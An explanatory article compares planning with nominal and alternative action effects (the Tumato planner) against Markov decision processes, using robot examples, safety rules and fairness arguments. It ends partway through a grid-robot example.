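# Planning with nominal and alternative action effects or with Markov decision processes when outcome probabilities are unknown

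## Two ways to describe what an action may do

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing in advance the actions by which a machine can reach a goal. A planning program, or planner, uses a model that describes the situations that can arise and what each action does in them. The simplest models give every action one certain result. Real actions sometimes go wrong, and two kinds of model allow for this. A *non-deterministic model* gives each action a set of possible next states without probabilities. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) gives each action in each state a probability distribution over next states, with costs or rewards. An engineer who has watched a machine at work can usually list the possible next states, but the probabilities have to be measured, and for many actions nobody has measured them.

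### A robot that fetches a part

Take a mobile robot that has to bring a metal part from a shelf to a workbench. A *state* is a full description of the situation, as far as the model goes. Here it has two entries: where the robot stands (dock, shelf or bench) and where the part is (on the shelf, on board the robot, on the floor or on the bench). That makes twelve states. The *goal* is the set of states in which the part lies on the bench. The *actions* are driving from place to place, picking up the part with a gripper, and putting it down. Suppose that driving and putting down always work. Picking up does not, and a modeller can describe it in any of three ways (the probabilities are illustrative):

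| State after the pick-up | One certain effect | Set of possible effects | Probability for each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part on board | certain | possible | 0.90 |
| Part still on the shelf | absent | possible | 0.08 |
| Part on the floor | absent | possible | 0.02 |

The intended result, with the part on board, is the action's *nominal effect*. The other two are *alternative effects*, which are unintended but foreseeable outcomes with no probabilities assigned. Tumato, a planner for robots, uses nominal and alternative effects. Planning languages also have a notation for sets of possible effects. *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning* (Sardiña, 2025) uses the keyword "oneof" to describe picking up a toy block, where either nothing changes or the hand holds the block.

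A set of three outcomes leaves their probabilities unspecified, so it does not imply that each has a probability of one third. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, and the middle column of the table lists the support of the distribution in the last column. If the part fell to the floor in 40 pick-ups out of 100 instead of 2, the middle column would stay the same, although the probabilities in the last column would change a great deal.

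The example assumes *full observability*: after every action the robot's sensors show exactly which state has come about. The planner cannot foresee whether the gripper will miss, but a camera shows the miss once it has happened. (Where sensors leave the state in doubt, planners need a harder model, the partially observable MDP.)

A fixed sequence of actions is therefore a poor plan. If the sequence is drive, pick up, drive, put down and the gripper misses, the robot arrives at the bench with nothing to put there. Planners for uncertain actions instead produce a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state it covers. The robot observes the state, looks up the action, performs it and observes again, until it reaches a state the policy doesn't cover. A *complete policy* assigns an action to every valid state in the model, here all twelve, including those the robot should never get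 into.

Policies of this sort have no memory. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to try a door twice and then go to another door. No policy over the states of the door can express this instruction, because the door is in the same closed state before the first try and after the second. To represent such behaviour, a modeller has to add a counter to the state.

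### What a plan can guarantee

When actions can have several outcomes, plans differ in how strongly they guarantee reaching the goal. A *weak plan* reaches the goal under at least one sequence of outcomes. Given the table above, one weak plan is to drive to the shelf, repeat the pickup until the part is on board, drive to the bench, and put the part down. This works if the gripper closes on the part, but fails if the part lands on the floor, where this robot's arm can't reach it.

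With the part on the floor, the robot is in a *dead end*, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) distinguishes explicit dead ends, in which no action applies, from implicit ones, in which actions still apply but none can lead to the goal. The robot can still drive around, so its dead end is implicit. Implicit dead ends are more troublesome because a planner cannot recognise them just by checking whether any action applies.

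A *strong plan* reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps, whatever the outcomes of its actions. Suppose the part lies in a tray, and the robot can also slide a fork under the tray and carry it away with the part, slowly but without fail. The robot can then drive to the tray, pick it up with the fork, drive to the destination and put it down, which always takes four steps.

A *strong cyclic plan* lies in between. It keeps the goal reachable from every state that can arise, perhaps after repeated tries. If the shelf has a rim that stops the part from falling, the pick-up has only two possible outcomes, a grip or a miss. Repeating the pick-up after every miss is then a strong cyclic plan, though no number of tries guarantees a grip.

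Whether the robot ever succeeds under such a plan depends on *fairness*, the assumption that an action tried repeatedly in the same state does not avoid an outcome forever. Sardiña's slides call a run unfair if it passes through some state infinitely often but one of the possible outcomes there occurs only finitely often. Rolling a die until it shows a six is fair, and so, for most purposes, is driving round the block until a parking space turns up. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), the successor to the 2016 textbook, gives an example of how the assumption can fail. Repeatedly pressing an unreliable power button will eventually turn a device on, but pressing a broken one never will, and the two cases look the same after five failed presses.

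The terms for these plans vary. Both textbooks call a weak plan a solution, a strong cyclic plan a safe solution (this includes strong plans), and a strong plan an acyclic safe solution. Writers on MDPs call safe policies "proper" and have no separate term for a strong plan.

A *safety rule* is a condition that every possible next state must satisfy, for example that the part never lies on the floor, where someone might trip over it. The planner discards any action with a listed outcome that breaks the rule. Without the rim, this rule still allows the fork but forbids the pick-up, whether the drop rate is one in fifty or one in five million, because the model does not include probabilities. Safety rules, like the three grades of plan, depend only on which outcomes are possible, so knowing the exact probabilities would not change the result.

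### What probabilities add

Ghallab and colleagues define a probabilistic planning domain, their version of the MDP, as a tuple (S, A, γ, Pr, cost). Here S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when the robot performs action a in state s. Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and it is above zero exactly for the members of γ(s, a). The cost(s, a) is a positive number, such as seconds or euros. A planning problem adds a start state and a set of goal states. Removing Pr and cost from the tuple leaves the non-deterministic model, (S, A, γ).

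The definition assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property) and that the probabilities stay the same over time (stationarity). Ghallab and colleagues point out that these are properties of the model, not of the world. If the past matters, a modeller can often fix the model by including the relevant history in the state.

The usual quantity to optimise is the expected cost of reaching the goal. Write V(s) for the lowest expected cost from state s. When the robot can reach the goal from every state, V satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

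```
V(s) = 0                                                     if s is a goal state
V(s) = min over a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]   otherwise
```

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The cost of a state is the cost of the best action there plus the average cost of the states that action may lead to. The best policy takes the action that attains the minimum in each state. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, starts from a guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats until the values settle. According to the 2016 textbook's estimate, this takes milliseconds for a few thousand states. Realistic problems can have far too many states to enumerate, but for small problems, finding the input numbers is harder than the computation.

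Suppose the shelf has its rim again, and a pick-up takes 10 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.9. The expected time T until the part is on board satisfies T = 10 + 0.1 · T, which gives about 11.1 seconds. In general, it is 10/p for a success probability p. If forking the tray takes 30 seconds, an MDP planner chooses the gripper whenever p is above one third. With p = 0.9, the gripper is faster on average, but the fork is better in the worst case because the gripper has no upper limit on its time. After three tries, which take as long as forking the tray, one part in a thousand is still on the shelf. Ghallab and colleagues use the same comparison, between an action that may loop and a longer route without loops, to show where the two models differ. They add that a plan without loops can be preferable whatever the parameters are, especially in safety-critical applications and when the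 parameters are hard to estimate.

Without the rim, the part may fall and the robot may never reach the goal, so the expected cost of reaching it is no longer a well-defined finite number for a policy that uses the gripper. The planner can instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal. If every transition into a goal state has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, a policy's expected total reward equals its probability of success. With the figures in the table, this probability P for the gripper satisfies P = 0.90 + 0.08 · P, so P is about 0.978. For the fork, P is 1.

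That leaves a choice between the gripper, which succeeds 97.8 per cent of the time and takes about 11 seconds, and the fork, which always succeeds but takes 30. One method in the textbook picks the fastest of the policies with the highest probability of success, which here is the fork. Another picks the fastest policy whose probability of success is above a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, that is the gripper. But suppose the true probabilities are 0.82 for a grip, 0.08 for a miss and 0.10 for a drop. The gripper's success rate is then about 89 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the fork is the right choice. Both methods therefore need *calibrated probabilities*, meaning probabilities that match how often the outcomes occur in operation.

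### Why a probability may be unknown

Nau's slides give two reasons to plan without outcome probabilities. The probabilities may be unavailable, or the designer may want a policy that works for all possible outcomes and so does not need them. When the probabilities are unavailable, the remedy depends on why.

The outcome may be rare. Three hundred pick-ups without a drop rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only drop rates above one in a hundred. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 such pick-ups, and few workshops will wait for that much data. For very rare events such as component failures, Ghallab and colleagues recommend relying on diagnosis and recovery instead of the planning model.

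The rate may drift as gripper pads wear or if a supplier changes the finish of the part, so last year's frequency may no longer be accurate. The modeller can add pad wear to the state, but this splits the data. With five levels of wear, the engineers need five estimates, each from a fraction of the records, and if they switch to another make of pad, they have to collect new data.

The causes may also lie outside the model, and this case does the most unnoticed damage. Suppose that nine parts in ten are dry and the gripper always holds them, while one in ten is oily and always slips. An engineer who records first tries will correctly find a miss rate of 10 per cent. An MDP with that number treats each try as independent, so it predicts that repeated tries will succeed with probability one, after 1.1 tries on average. In fact, retrying never works on the oily parts. The Markov property fails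 because the outcome depends on oil, which the state leaves out. Fairness fails for the same reason, so a non-deterministic planner that relies on retries also goes wrong. *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions* takes the general position that the world is best treated as deterministic, and that non-determinism comes from an agent's limited awareness and perception. On that view, the first remedy is a better sensor or a richer state, rather than a better estimate.

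Finally, another agent may choose the outcome. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, hold that some choices in a distributed system (several computers or other agents acting side by side) are inherently non-deterministic, and that modelling them with probabilities is "inappropriate, both philosophically and pragmatically". Iocchi, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Actions with Sensing under Qualitative and Probabilistic Uncertainty*, cite this view and apply it to a goalkeeper in robot football. The goalkeeper's action "align to ball" succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails. Its action "open legs", which blocks the ball, may or may not save the goal, and these outcomes have no probabilities because they depend on the speed and kind of the opponent's kick.

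Their planner can combine both sorts of action in one plan. It scores the plan from the end backwards, taking the average over outcomes with probabilities and the minimum over outcomes without them. If the goalkeeper has aligned itself, opening its legs is sure to save the goal, which scores 1. If it has not, the result depends on the opponent's kick, so the minimum is 0. Opening the legs straight away, with the alignment unknown, therefore scores 0. Aligning first and then opening the legs scores 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7. Under this model, the goalkeeper then saves at least seven shots in ten, however the opponent kicks.

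A team could film its opponents and count where their kicks go, but an opponent can react to how the counts are used. If the goalkeeper comes to rely on most kicks going left, the kicker does better by kicking right, and the counts are no longer a reliable guide. This supports Halpern and Tuttle's claim of principle better than Iocchi and colleagues' own reason, that nobody can evaluate the effects beforehand, which concerns only missing information. Not every other agent is an opponent, though. In the textbooks' running example, a harbour, the result of parking a container depends on whether other vehicles have already filled the storage areas. Those vehicles are not trying to obstruct this container, and a year of occupancy records might give quite usable probabilities. The case for leaving probabilities out is strongest where the other agent gains from the planner's mistakes.

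### When the nominal effect is enough

A simpler option than either model is to keep only the nominal effect and deal with failures during execution. In the 2016 textbook, Ghallab and colleagues call this a design choice that still makes sense in many cases. The planner assumes that every action succeeds. The machine then monitors execution and recovers from any failure it detects, either by planning again from its current state or by using a ready-made recovery routine. A non-deterministic model is more accurate and lets the designer plan the recovery beforehand, but accounting for all the outcomes can be much more complicated, both to think through and to compute.

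For the robot with the rim on its shelf, the simple scheme loses nothing. When the gripper misses, the camera shows the part still on the shelf, and the planner runs again and returns the same pick-up. Without the rim, the scheme works only until the first drop. Replanning then starts from a dead end and finds no plan. Using the fork would have avoided this, but the planner never considered it because the model did not include drops. The choice therefore depends less on how often actions fail than on whether the robot can recover when they do.

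Some actions have no nominal effect. The textbook's examples include a coin toss, a robot's sensing action, and an online payment where the customer may choose cash, credit card or bank transfer. Software that handles the payment has to provide for each method equally, so it would make no sense to call one nominal and the others failures.

In its chapter on probabilistic models, the same book cautions that the contrast between nominal and erroneous effects may not be the most relevant one in practice. It criticises a classic test problem, a robot on a grid whose moves sometimes end in the wrong cell, as often unrealistic, because a real robot's lower-level control and localisation correct such slips before the planner has to deal with them. The book attributes most of the uncertainty that matters to observations and to events that the robot does not cause, such as a container arriving or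 a road closing.

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) extends the argument for monitoring to the richer models. In the pre-publication version, Ghallab and colleagues write that a non-deterministic model can still be wrong. An action in the policy may turn out not to apply, or may lead to a state that nobody listed, and the machine then has to replan just as it would with a deterministic model. Their firmest warning in the comparison is that a cyclic policy, which can retry actions, may loop forever. In safety-critical applications that may rule it out, even if it reaches the goal with probability one under an MDP.

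## A factory robot planned with nominal and alternative effects

Tumato, a robot planner from the Belgian university KU Leuven, computes a complete policy from a list of nominal and alternative effects. Its first version, presented in *Sound and complete reactive UAV behavior using constraint programming* (Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet, 2018), was for drones and gave every action a single certain effect. (Later papers date this version to 2017.) Its policies were already complete, so if an action left the drone in an unintended state, the policy still had an entry for that state. This gave some protection after an accident but did not prevent the accident itself. *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Vermaelen, 2023) reports that this protection was sufficient for some systems, to a certain extent, in preliminary experiments.

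Before extending Tumato, the group reviewed methods that use probabilities. *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees* (Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet, 2020) examines which safety guarantees each variant of the MDP can give. According to the survey, the ordinary MDP gives none, because it only maximises expected reward. A modeller can attach a large penalty to unsafe states, but if the penalty is very high, the machine may avoid even a small risk by making no progress at all, and if it is lower, the machine may take too many risks.

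Whether a penalty for dropping a part keeps the planner from choosing the gripper depends on the drop rate, which the engineer may not know. Suppose the part-fetching robot from the previous section incurs a penalty of 1,000 seconds for a dropped part, and its gripper takes 10 seconds a try and misses in 8 per cent of tries. If the gripper drops the part in 2 per cent of tries, its expected time, including the penalty, is (10 + 0.02 · 1,000) / 0.92, or about 33 seconds, so the planner chooses the fork, which takes 30. If the drop rate is 1 per cent, the expected time falls to about 22 seconds and the planner chooses the gripper.

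Several extensions of the MDP replace penalties with explicit limits. A constrained MDP limits an expected cost, such as a drone's power consumption. A chance-constrained MDP limits the probability of an event, such as flying into another machine. A path-constrained MDP limits the probability of a sequence of events, such as starting to land before the checks are complete. Vermaelen and colleagues warn that the resulting guarantees are only as accurate as the transition probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from earlier runs. Robust MDPs allow for errors in these estimates, but the survey lists no explicit safety guarantee for them. The researchers recommend studying how to combine robust MDPs with the extensions that have such a guarantee. Vermaelen and Holvoet chose not to use transition probabilities in Tumato.

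### The robot and its eight actions

In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) added alternative effects to the planner and applied it to a mobile robot in a demonstration factory. The battery-powered robot can drive in any direction and has a conveyor belt on top. When it docks at a workstation, the belt takes on a workpiece or passes one to the station. People share the floor with the robot, so a belt that runs at the wrong moment can drop a workpiece in front of someone.

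The model has four variables: location (corridor, charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2), battery (low or ok), load (loaded or free) and conveyor (on or off). That makes 4 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 32 states. A separate monitoring program translates sensor readings into these values. The robot has eight actions, whose durations are rough relative values:

| Action | Precondition | Nominal effect | Alternative effects | Duration |
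|---|---|---|---|---|
| move_to_workstation_1 | in corridor | at workstation 1 | still in corridor | 10 |
| move_to_workstation_2 | in corridor | at workstation 2 | none | 10 |
| move_to_charger | in corridor | at charger | none | 10 |
| move_to_corridor | not in corridor | in corridor | none | 2 |
| receive_workpiece | at workstation 1, free | conveyor on, loaded | conveyor on, free; or conveyor off, free | 3 |
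| deliver_workpiece | at workstation 2, loaded | conveyor on, free | conveyor on, loaded | 3 |
| stop_conveyor | conveyor on | conveyor off | none | 1 |
| charge | at charger | battery ok | none | 50 |

Variables that an effect does not mention keep their values. The action move_to_workstation_1 normally takes the robot from the corridor to the workstation. Its alternative effect, that the robot is still in the corridor, covers cases where something blocks the workstation or another robot occupies it.

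The action receive_workpiece has three possible outcomes. In the nominal outcome, the belt is running and the workpiece is on board the robot. If an oddly shaped workpiece gets stuck, the belt is running but the robot is still empty. If a workpiece is too heavy, it can block the belt, which leaves the robot empty and the belt off.

If the table lists no alternative effect for an action, the planner treats that action as always succeeding. The drive to workstation 2 is an example, although another robot could presumably occupy that workstation too. Vermaelen and Holvoet let the modeller decide for each workstation whether to list an alternative effect. The planner treats an omitted outcome as if it had a probability of zero.

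None of the eight actions makes the battery low. The real battery runs down, but in the model this change comes from outside. The policy can handle it only because it is complete, so it already has an entry for the new state when the monitoring program reports a low battery.

### Nominal effects for goals, all effects for safety

Tumato uses only the nominal effect of each action when it searches for a way to the goal, but it checks safety against every effect on the list. Vermaelen and Holvoet reason that a robot cannot rely on mishaps to reach its goal, but that a mishap can still endanger someone. The non-deterministic planners in the textbooks by Ghallab and colleagues do not distinguish between nominal and alternative effects, and may use any outcome to reach the goal.

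The factory robot has three goals, in order of priority: charge if its battery is low, unload if it is loaded, and load if it is empty. Suppose it is in the corridor with a good battery, nothing on board and the belt off. A plan for loading is to drive to workstation 1 and receive a workpiece. If both actions have their nominal effects, the robot is loaded and its belt is running. Unloading then takes four actions: stop the belt, return to the corridor, drive to workstation 2 and deliver.

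The robot has to stop its belt because of a safety rule. Vermaelen and Holvoet call a rule of this form a *state rule*, since it restricts the states that may follow an action. Theirs requires the conveyor to be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. They define the actions that the rules permit as follows:

```
allowed(a, s)  ⇔  ∀ effect ∈ effect(a, s) : effect ⇒ {state_rules}
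```

Here effect(a, s) is the set of all effects of action a in state s, both nominal and alternative. The planner may use a in s only if each of these effects leads to a state that satisfies every state rule.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor with its belt running, perhaps because someone switched it on by hand. This state breaks the rule, and the formula requires the next state to satisfy it. Driving to workstation 1 would satisfy the rule if the drive succeeded, because the rule does not apply at workstations. But the drive may leave the robot in the corridor with the belt still on, so the formula forbids it. The formula allows driving to workstation 2, which has no alternative effect, and stopping the belt. When several actions would restore safety, Tumato picks the fastest. Here that is stopping the belt, which has a duration of 1, compared with 10 for driving.

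The published policy contains this entry for a robot with a low battery. Vermaelen and Holvoet comment that driving to the charger would also have restored safety. But their rule as written also requires the belt to be off at the charger, so driving there would not have restored safety, though the policy's choice of action is still correct.

The drive to workstation 2 shows a limit of state rules, which apply to the state after an action but not to what happens during it. The rule is meant to prevent the robot from driving along the corridor with the belt running, but the formula allows it because the belt may run once the robot has arrived. Tumato avoids such a drive here only because stopping the belt takes less time.

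The planner handles simultaneous actions more cautiously. An empty robot at workstation 2 with its belt on could in principle stop the belt and drive at the same time, because the two actions use different parts of the robot. But if it reaches the corridor before the belt has stopped, it breaks the rule. Tumato therefore assumes that any one of the simultaneous actions may take effect first, and it requires every outcome of each to be safe. In this state, the policy is only to stop the belt.

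### One state rule in place of several reaction rules

The original Tumato had no state rules. Users had to write *reaction rules*, which require or forbid a particular action in particular states. To keep the belt off in the corridor and at the charger, the 2023 specification would need at least three:

- If the robot is in the corridor or at the charger and the belt is on, stop the belt.
- If the robot is in either place and the belt is off, do not receive or deliver a workpiece.
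- If the belt is on, do not drive to the corridor, the charger or workstation 1.

The user has to work out the one order and five prohibitions in these rules by hand. The ban on driving to workstation 1 is easy to miss because it is needed only if the drive fails. Anyone who adds an action that can start the belt or move the robot also has to revise the rules. With a state rule, the planner derives the prohibitions from the list of effects, even for actions that the user adds later.

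Vermaelen and Holvoet conclude that the new approach needs an order of magnitude fewer rules. In their example, the number of rules falls only from three to one, though the difference would grow with the number of locations and actions. Reaction rules remain useful for immediate responses, such as braking when the robot detects an obstacle.

### Restoring safety in one step

Eight of the 32 states break the state rule because the belt is on while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. No permitted action leads from a safe state into one of these eight, but an outside influence might, so the policy has entries for them too. Tumato applies the same formula to these states as to all others, so a single action must restore safety. If no action can, the planner reports the state to the user and produces no policy.

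Adding a second rule makes this requirement awkward. Suppose the modeller adds the robot's signalling beacon to the state, along with an action that lights it and a rule that it must be lit in the corridor. If the robot is in the corridor with its belt running and its beacon dark, it should stop the belt and light the beacon, in either order. But stopping the belt leaves the beacon dark, and lighting the beacon leaves the belt running, so the formula forbids both actions. It also forbids performing them together, because one may take effect before the other. The only permitted action is to drive to workstation 2, where neither rule applies, so the robot would drive along the corridor with its belt running and its beacon dark.

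If the drive to workstation 2 had an alternative effect like that of the drive to workstation 1, a single state with two faults would have no permitted action, and the user would get no policy for any state. The user could explicitly assume that this state never arises, but then the robot would have no instructions if it did. Vermaelen and Holvoet list as future work both recovery over several steps and weights that distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

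### One constraint problem for each state

Tumato computes its policy by solving a separate *constraint satisfaction problem* for each valid state. Solving such a problem means giving each variable one of its allowed values so that all the conditions are met. Here the variables describe which actions the robot performs at each step of a plan and which state it is in afterwards. The conditions express the actions' preconditions and effects, the safety rules and the goal. They also prevent two simultaneous actions from using the same part of the robot, such as its motors. Choco-solver, a general-purpose program, searches for suitable values.

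Each solution is a plan with a limited number of steps, at most five for the factory robot. Tumato keeps only the first step as the policy's entry for the starting state, then moves on to the next state. Five steps are enough in this model because the goal is never more than four nominal steps away. In a larger factory, if the limit were too low, the goal would seem unreachable from some states that are merely far from it.

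A policy built from the first steps of separate plans could send the robot in circles. One plan might begin by driving from the corridor to the charger, while the plan for the charger begins by driving back. The robot would reach the goal if it followed either plan to the end, but it never would by alternating between the two first steps. Tumato prevents such conflicts by adding constraints during the computation until the plans are consistent. For the factory robot, the number of constraints grows from 518 to 5,266, and the number of decision variables from 823 to 8,487.

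If any valid state has no plan, Tumato returns no policy and reports the state. This is stricter than requiring a strong plan from one starting point. When the shelf has no rim, the part-fetching robot has a strong plan that uses the fork, but its model also includes states with the part on the floor, from which no plan reaches the goal. Tumato would reject the model until the modeller excluded those states or gave the robot a way to pick parts up from the floor. The modeller therefore learns about the dead end before the robot starts work.

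Vermaelen and Holvoet timed the planner on a laptop-class 1.6 GHz dual-core Intel Core i5. The model with 32 states and 8 actions took between 2 and 3 seconds. A model with 2,688 valid states and 18 actions took about 75 seconds, or roughly 28 milliseconds per state. If the time per state stayed the same, a model with a million states would take nearly eight hours. That is tolerable for a policy that is computed only once, but every additional two-valued variable doubles the number of states. Two measurements also give little evidence of how the time per state grows with the number of actions. Restoring safety in the best way raises another concern about time, because the solver has to find the best solution instead of any solution. They report that this becomes slower as plans get longer and unsafe states more numerous.

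Tumato's advantage over an MDP has to be that it needs a list of outcomes as input but no measurements. Speed is no reason to prefer it, because value iteration needs only milliseconds for a few thousand states, by the textbook estimate in the previous section.

### Whether the policy always reaches its goal

Vermaelen and Holvoet published the extended planner as Tumato 2.0 in 2024. Their 2025 paper, *LTL Semantics for Tumato*, restates its specification language in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a notation for describing what happens along a sequence of states. In LTL, X means "in the next state", F means "at some point" and G means "always". A state rule with condition b becomes GXb, which means that at every point, b holds in the next state.

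They also argue that Tumato's policies are strong cyclic plans. For this they assume a kind of fairness in which an action performed repeatedly will at some point have its nominal effect. This assumption is weaker than the one in the previous section, which covered every possible outcome, because it doesn't require alternative effects to ever occur.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot runs forever without reaching its goal. Among the states it visits again and again, take the one closest to the goal. In that state, the policy prescribes an action whose nominal effect leads closer to the goal. If the robot never gets closer, that effect never occurs, which contradicts fairness.

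Whether the proof succeeds depends on which events must recur infinitely often. Suppose that fairness applies to each action in each state: if the robot performs an action in a given state infinitely often, the nominal effect follows there infinitely often. Let d(s) be the number of steps from state s to the goal when every action has its nominal effect. Because there are finitely many states, a run that never ends must visit some of them infinitely often. Let s be one of these with the smallest d. The robot performs the policy's action in s infinitely often, so by fairness it also reaches the next state on the nominal path infinitely often. That state has a smaller d, which contradicts the choice of s. The robot must therefore reach the goal.

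Now suppose only that each action has its nominal effect infinitely often, though not necessarily in every state. Divide the corridor into a far half and a near half, and give the robot an action "advance", which takes it from the far half to the near half and from there to the workstation. Advancing from the far half always works, but advancing from the near half always fails because another robot occupies the workstation. Each time it fails, the robot retreats to the far half to make room, so it moves back and forth forever. The action "advance" has its nominal effect every second time, so it does not fail indefinitely. The last step of the published proof is nevertheless false in this run, because the robot never reaches the goal.

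The wording in the paper, that an action executed repeatedly will have its nominal effect, does not mention the state. The stronger version that the proof needs can be written in LTL:

```
GF(s ∧ a)  →  GF(s ∧ a ∧ X n)
```

Here n is the nominal effect of action a, and each action takes one step. The formula means that if the robot performs a in state s infinitely often, then n follows infinitely often. It must hold for every state s and the action a that the policy assigns to s. This fairness condition is an ordinary LTL formula, although Vermaelen and Holvoet write that LTL cannot directly express Tumato's bias towards nominal outcomes. Their claim is true of how the planner searches for plans.

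The gap in the proof matters only if an alternative effect can take the robot further from its goal, as the retreat does. No alternative effect in the 2023 factory model can do this. A failed drive leaves the robot in the corridor, and a failed transfer leaves it at the workstation, so failures only delay it. Each nominal effect then brings the robot one step closer to its goal, so even the weaker assumption is enough for the proof.

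The assumption may not hold in the factory. After a workpiece that is too heavy blocks the belt, the robot is at workstation 1 with nothing on board and its belt off. These values are the same as before it tried to receive the workpiece, so under the policy it tries again. If the workpiece is still there, it is still too heavy, and the robot can keep trying forever without breaking a safety rule or loading anything.

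In the 2023 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet advise that if an action can fail indefinitely, the modeller should correct the model or the engineers should change how the robot performs the action. For the heavy workpiece, the modeller could add a variable for a blocked belt and an action that calls for help. Tumato cannot detect when such a change is needed, because the list of effects is the same whether a workpiece blocks the belt once or every time.

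Interruptions can also keep the robot from its goal. Charging has priority over transport, so if the battery became low on every trip to workstation 2, the robot would turn back each time and deliver nothing, even if every action had its nominal effect. Vermaelen and Holvoet advise that the monitoring program report the battery as ok only after a sufficient charge, since otherwise the robot works in undesirably short cycles.

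### Actions without an intended outcome

A coin toss does not fit this scheme because neither outcome is nominal. If the modeller made heads the nominal effect and tails the alternative, Tumato would find plans for goals that need heads but not for goals that need tails, because alternative effects do not count towards goals.

Vermaelen and Holvoet solve this by modelling the toss as two actions, one with heads as its nominal effect and tails as its alternative, and one with the two swapped. The planner can then use whichever version leads to the goal. If the coin lands on the other side, the policy has an entry for that state too. The safety check is unaffected because both versions have the same two outcomes.

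The workaround is harmless for a real coin, because both sides come up if one tosses often enough, so the fairness assumption holds for both actions. It is less convincing where someone else decides the outcome. The online payment from the previous section would become three actions, one for each method of payment. If the goal were reachable only after a card payment, the planner would choose the card action, and the plan would work only if the customer eventually paid by card. Vermaelen and Holvoet restrict their work to fair actions and leave out adversaries, but the fairness assumption also fails for an ordinary customer who has no card.

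### Tests against hand-written code

The 2023 experiments measured the planner's running time and included an inspection of a few entries of its policy. Comparing its policies with those of other methods was left for later work. *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) compared Tumato with programs written by hand by participants with different levels of experience in computer science. The study examined how well the programs worked, how safe they were, how they coped with uncertain outcomes, and how easy they were to adapt and extend. Vermaelen and Holvoet found that hand-written code allows some flexibility in development but lacks the rigorous safety guarantees of formal methods. They describe the study as the first with participants to evaluate a formal method for safe and robust autonomous behaviour.

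The result supports automatic planning over hand-written code, at least according to the planner's developers. It isn't evidence for leaving out probabilities, because an MDP planner also computes its policy from a model and could have had a similar advantage over the participants. No published study seems to compare Tumato directly with an MDP planner.

On the published factory model, such a test would probably show little difference in normal operation. The robot can get workpieces only at workstation 1 and deliver them only at workstation 2, so it has no better option than to retry a failed drive or transfer, however often these fail. Knowing the probabilities would help predict how many workpieces the robot moves in an hour, but would hardly change its actions.

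This would change if a workstation 3 also supplied workpieces, and driving there took 25 time units and always succeeded. An attempt to reach workstation 1 takes 10 units and succeeds with probability p, so the robot needs 10/p units on average to get there. An MDP planner would choose workstation 1 if p is above 0.4 and workstation 3 otherwise. Tumato would accept either, partly because it has no value for p, but also because it uses durations only to choose among ways of restoring safety. In a safe state it ignores them, so it would not prefer the shorter drive even if both were certain to succeed.

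### The authors' case against probabilities

Vermaelen and Holvoet give two reasons for leaving probabilities out. In the 2023 paper, they write that alternative outcomes occur too sporadically for anyone to determine accurate probabilities. In the 2025 paper on LTL, they add that probabilities are hard to maintain in a changing environment. They still define an alternative effect as less likely than the nominal one, and they say that one should not treat action effects as fully non-deterministic. The modeller therefore makes a rough judgement about probability when dividing effects into nominal and alternative, but does not have to measure anything.

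The argument from rarity is convincing for a workpiece heavy enough to block the belt, if that happens once a year. It is weaker for an occupied workstation, because a robot that makes dozens of trips a day soon produces enough data for an estimate. If 40 of 400 drives fail, the estimated failure rate is 10 per cent, give or take about 3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the drives are independent and traffic in the factory stays much the same. A rougher estimate is often accurate enough for the decision. Choosing between workstations 1 and 3, for example, would take far fewer drives, because the choice depends on whether the failure rate is above or below 60 per cent.

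Vermaelen and Holvoet also claim that avoiding probabilities makes Tumato more reliable in dynamic environments. They are right that a wrong estimate cannot affect its safety check, but a planner can have this advantage and still use probabilities. It could use the formula for allowed(a, s) to remove every forbidden action, then solve an MDP with the remaining actions. A wrong probability might make the robot slower, but it could not make the robot break a state rule as long as the list of outcomes was complete. The 2020 survey describes a related method, a path-constrained MDP in which the permitted probability of reaching an unsafe state is exactly zero. Whether a policy meets that limit depends only on which outcomes have nonzero probability.

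According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, an MDP would be a better choice than Tumato for anyone who can determine the probabilities accurately.

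## A robot on a small grid, planned with and without probabilities

The 2023 Tumato paper also contains a smaller example, a robot on a grid, which is small enough to solve by hand with either kind of model. Vermaelen and Holvoet use it only to introduce alternative effects and give no probabilities. Adding a probability shows which of a planner's answers depend on that probability.

### The grid without probabilities

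The grid has five rows and five columns. The 16 outer cells, marked # below, are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to a staircase. The robot starts at S and has to reach D.

```
#  #  #  #  #
#  a  b  c  #
#  S  m  D  #
#  u  v  w  #
#  #  #  #  #
```

The robot can move up, down, left or right by one cell. According to Vermaelen and Holvoet, a move may also end in either of two unintended cells. Take these to be the cells diagonally ahead, so that a move to the right from S normally ends in m but may drift to b or v. The safety rule is that the robot must never be in an outer cell. Tumato permits a move only if all three of its outcomes satisfy this rule, which leaves few moves:

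| Cell | Permitted moves | Cells where the robot may end up |
|---|---|---|
| S | right | m, b, v |
| b | down | m, S, D |
| v | up | m, S, D |
| m | all four | the cell it aims for and the corners on either side of that cell |
| a, c, u, w | none | – |

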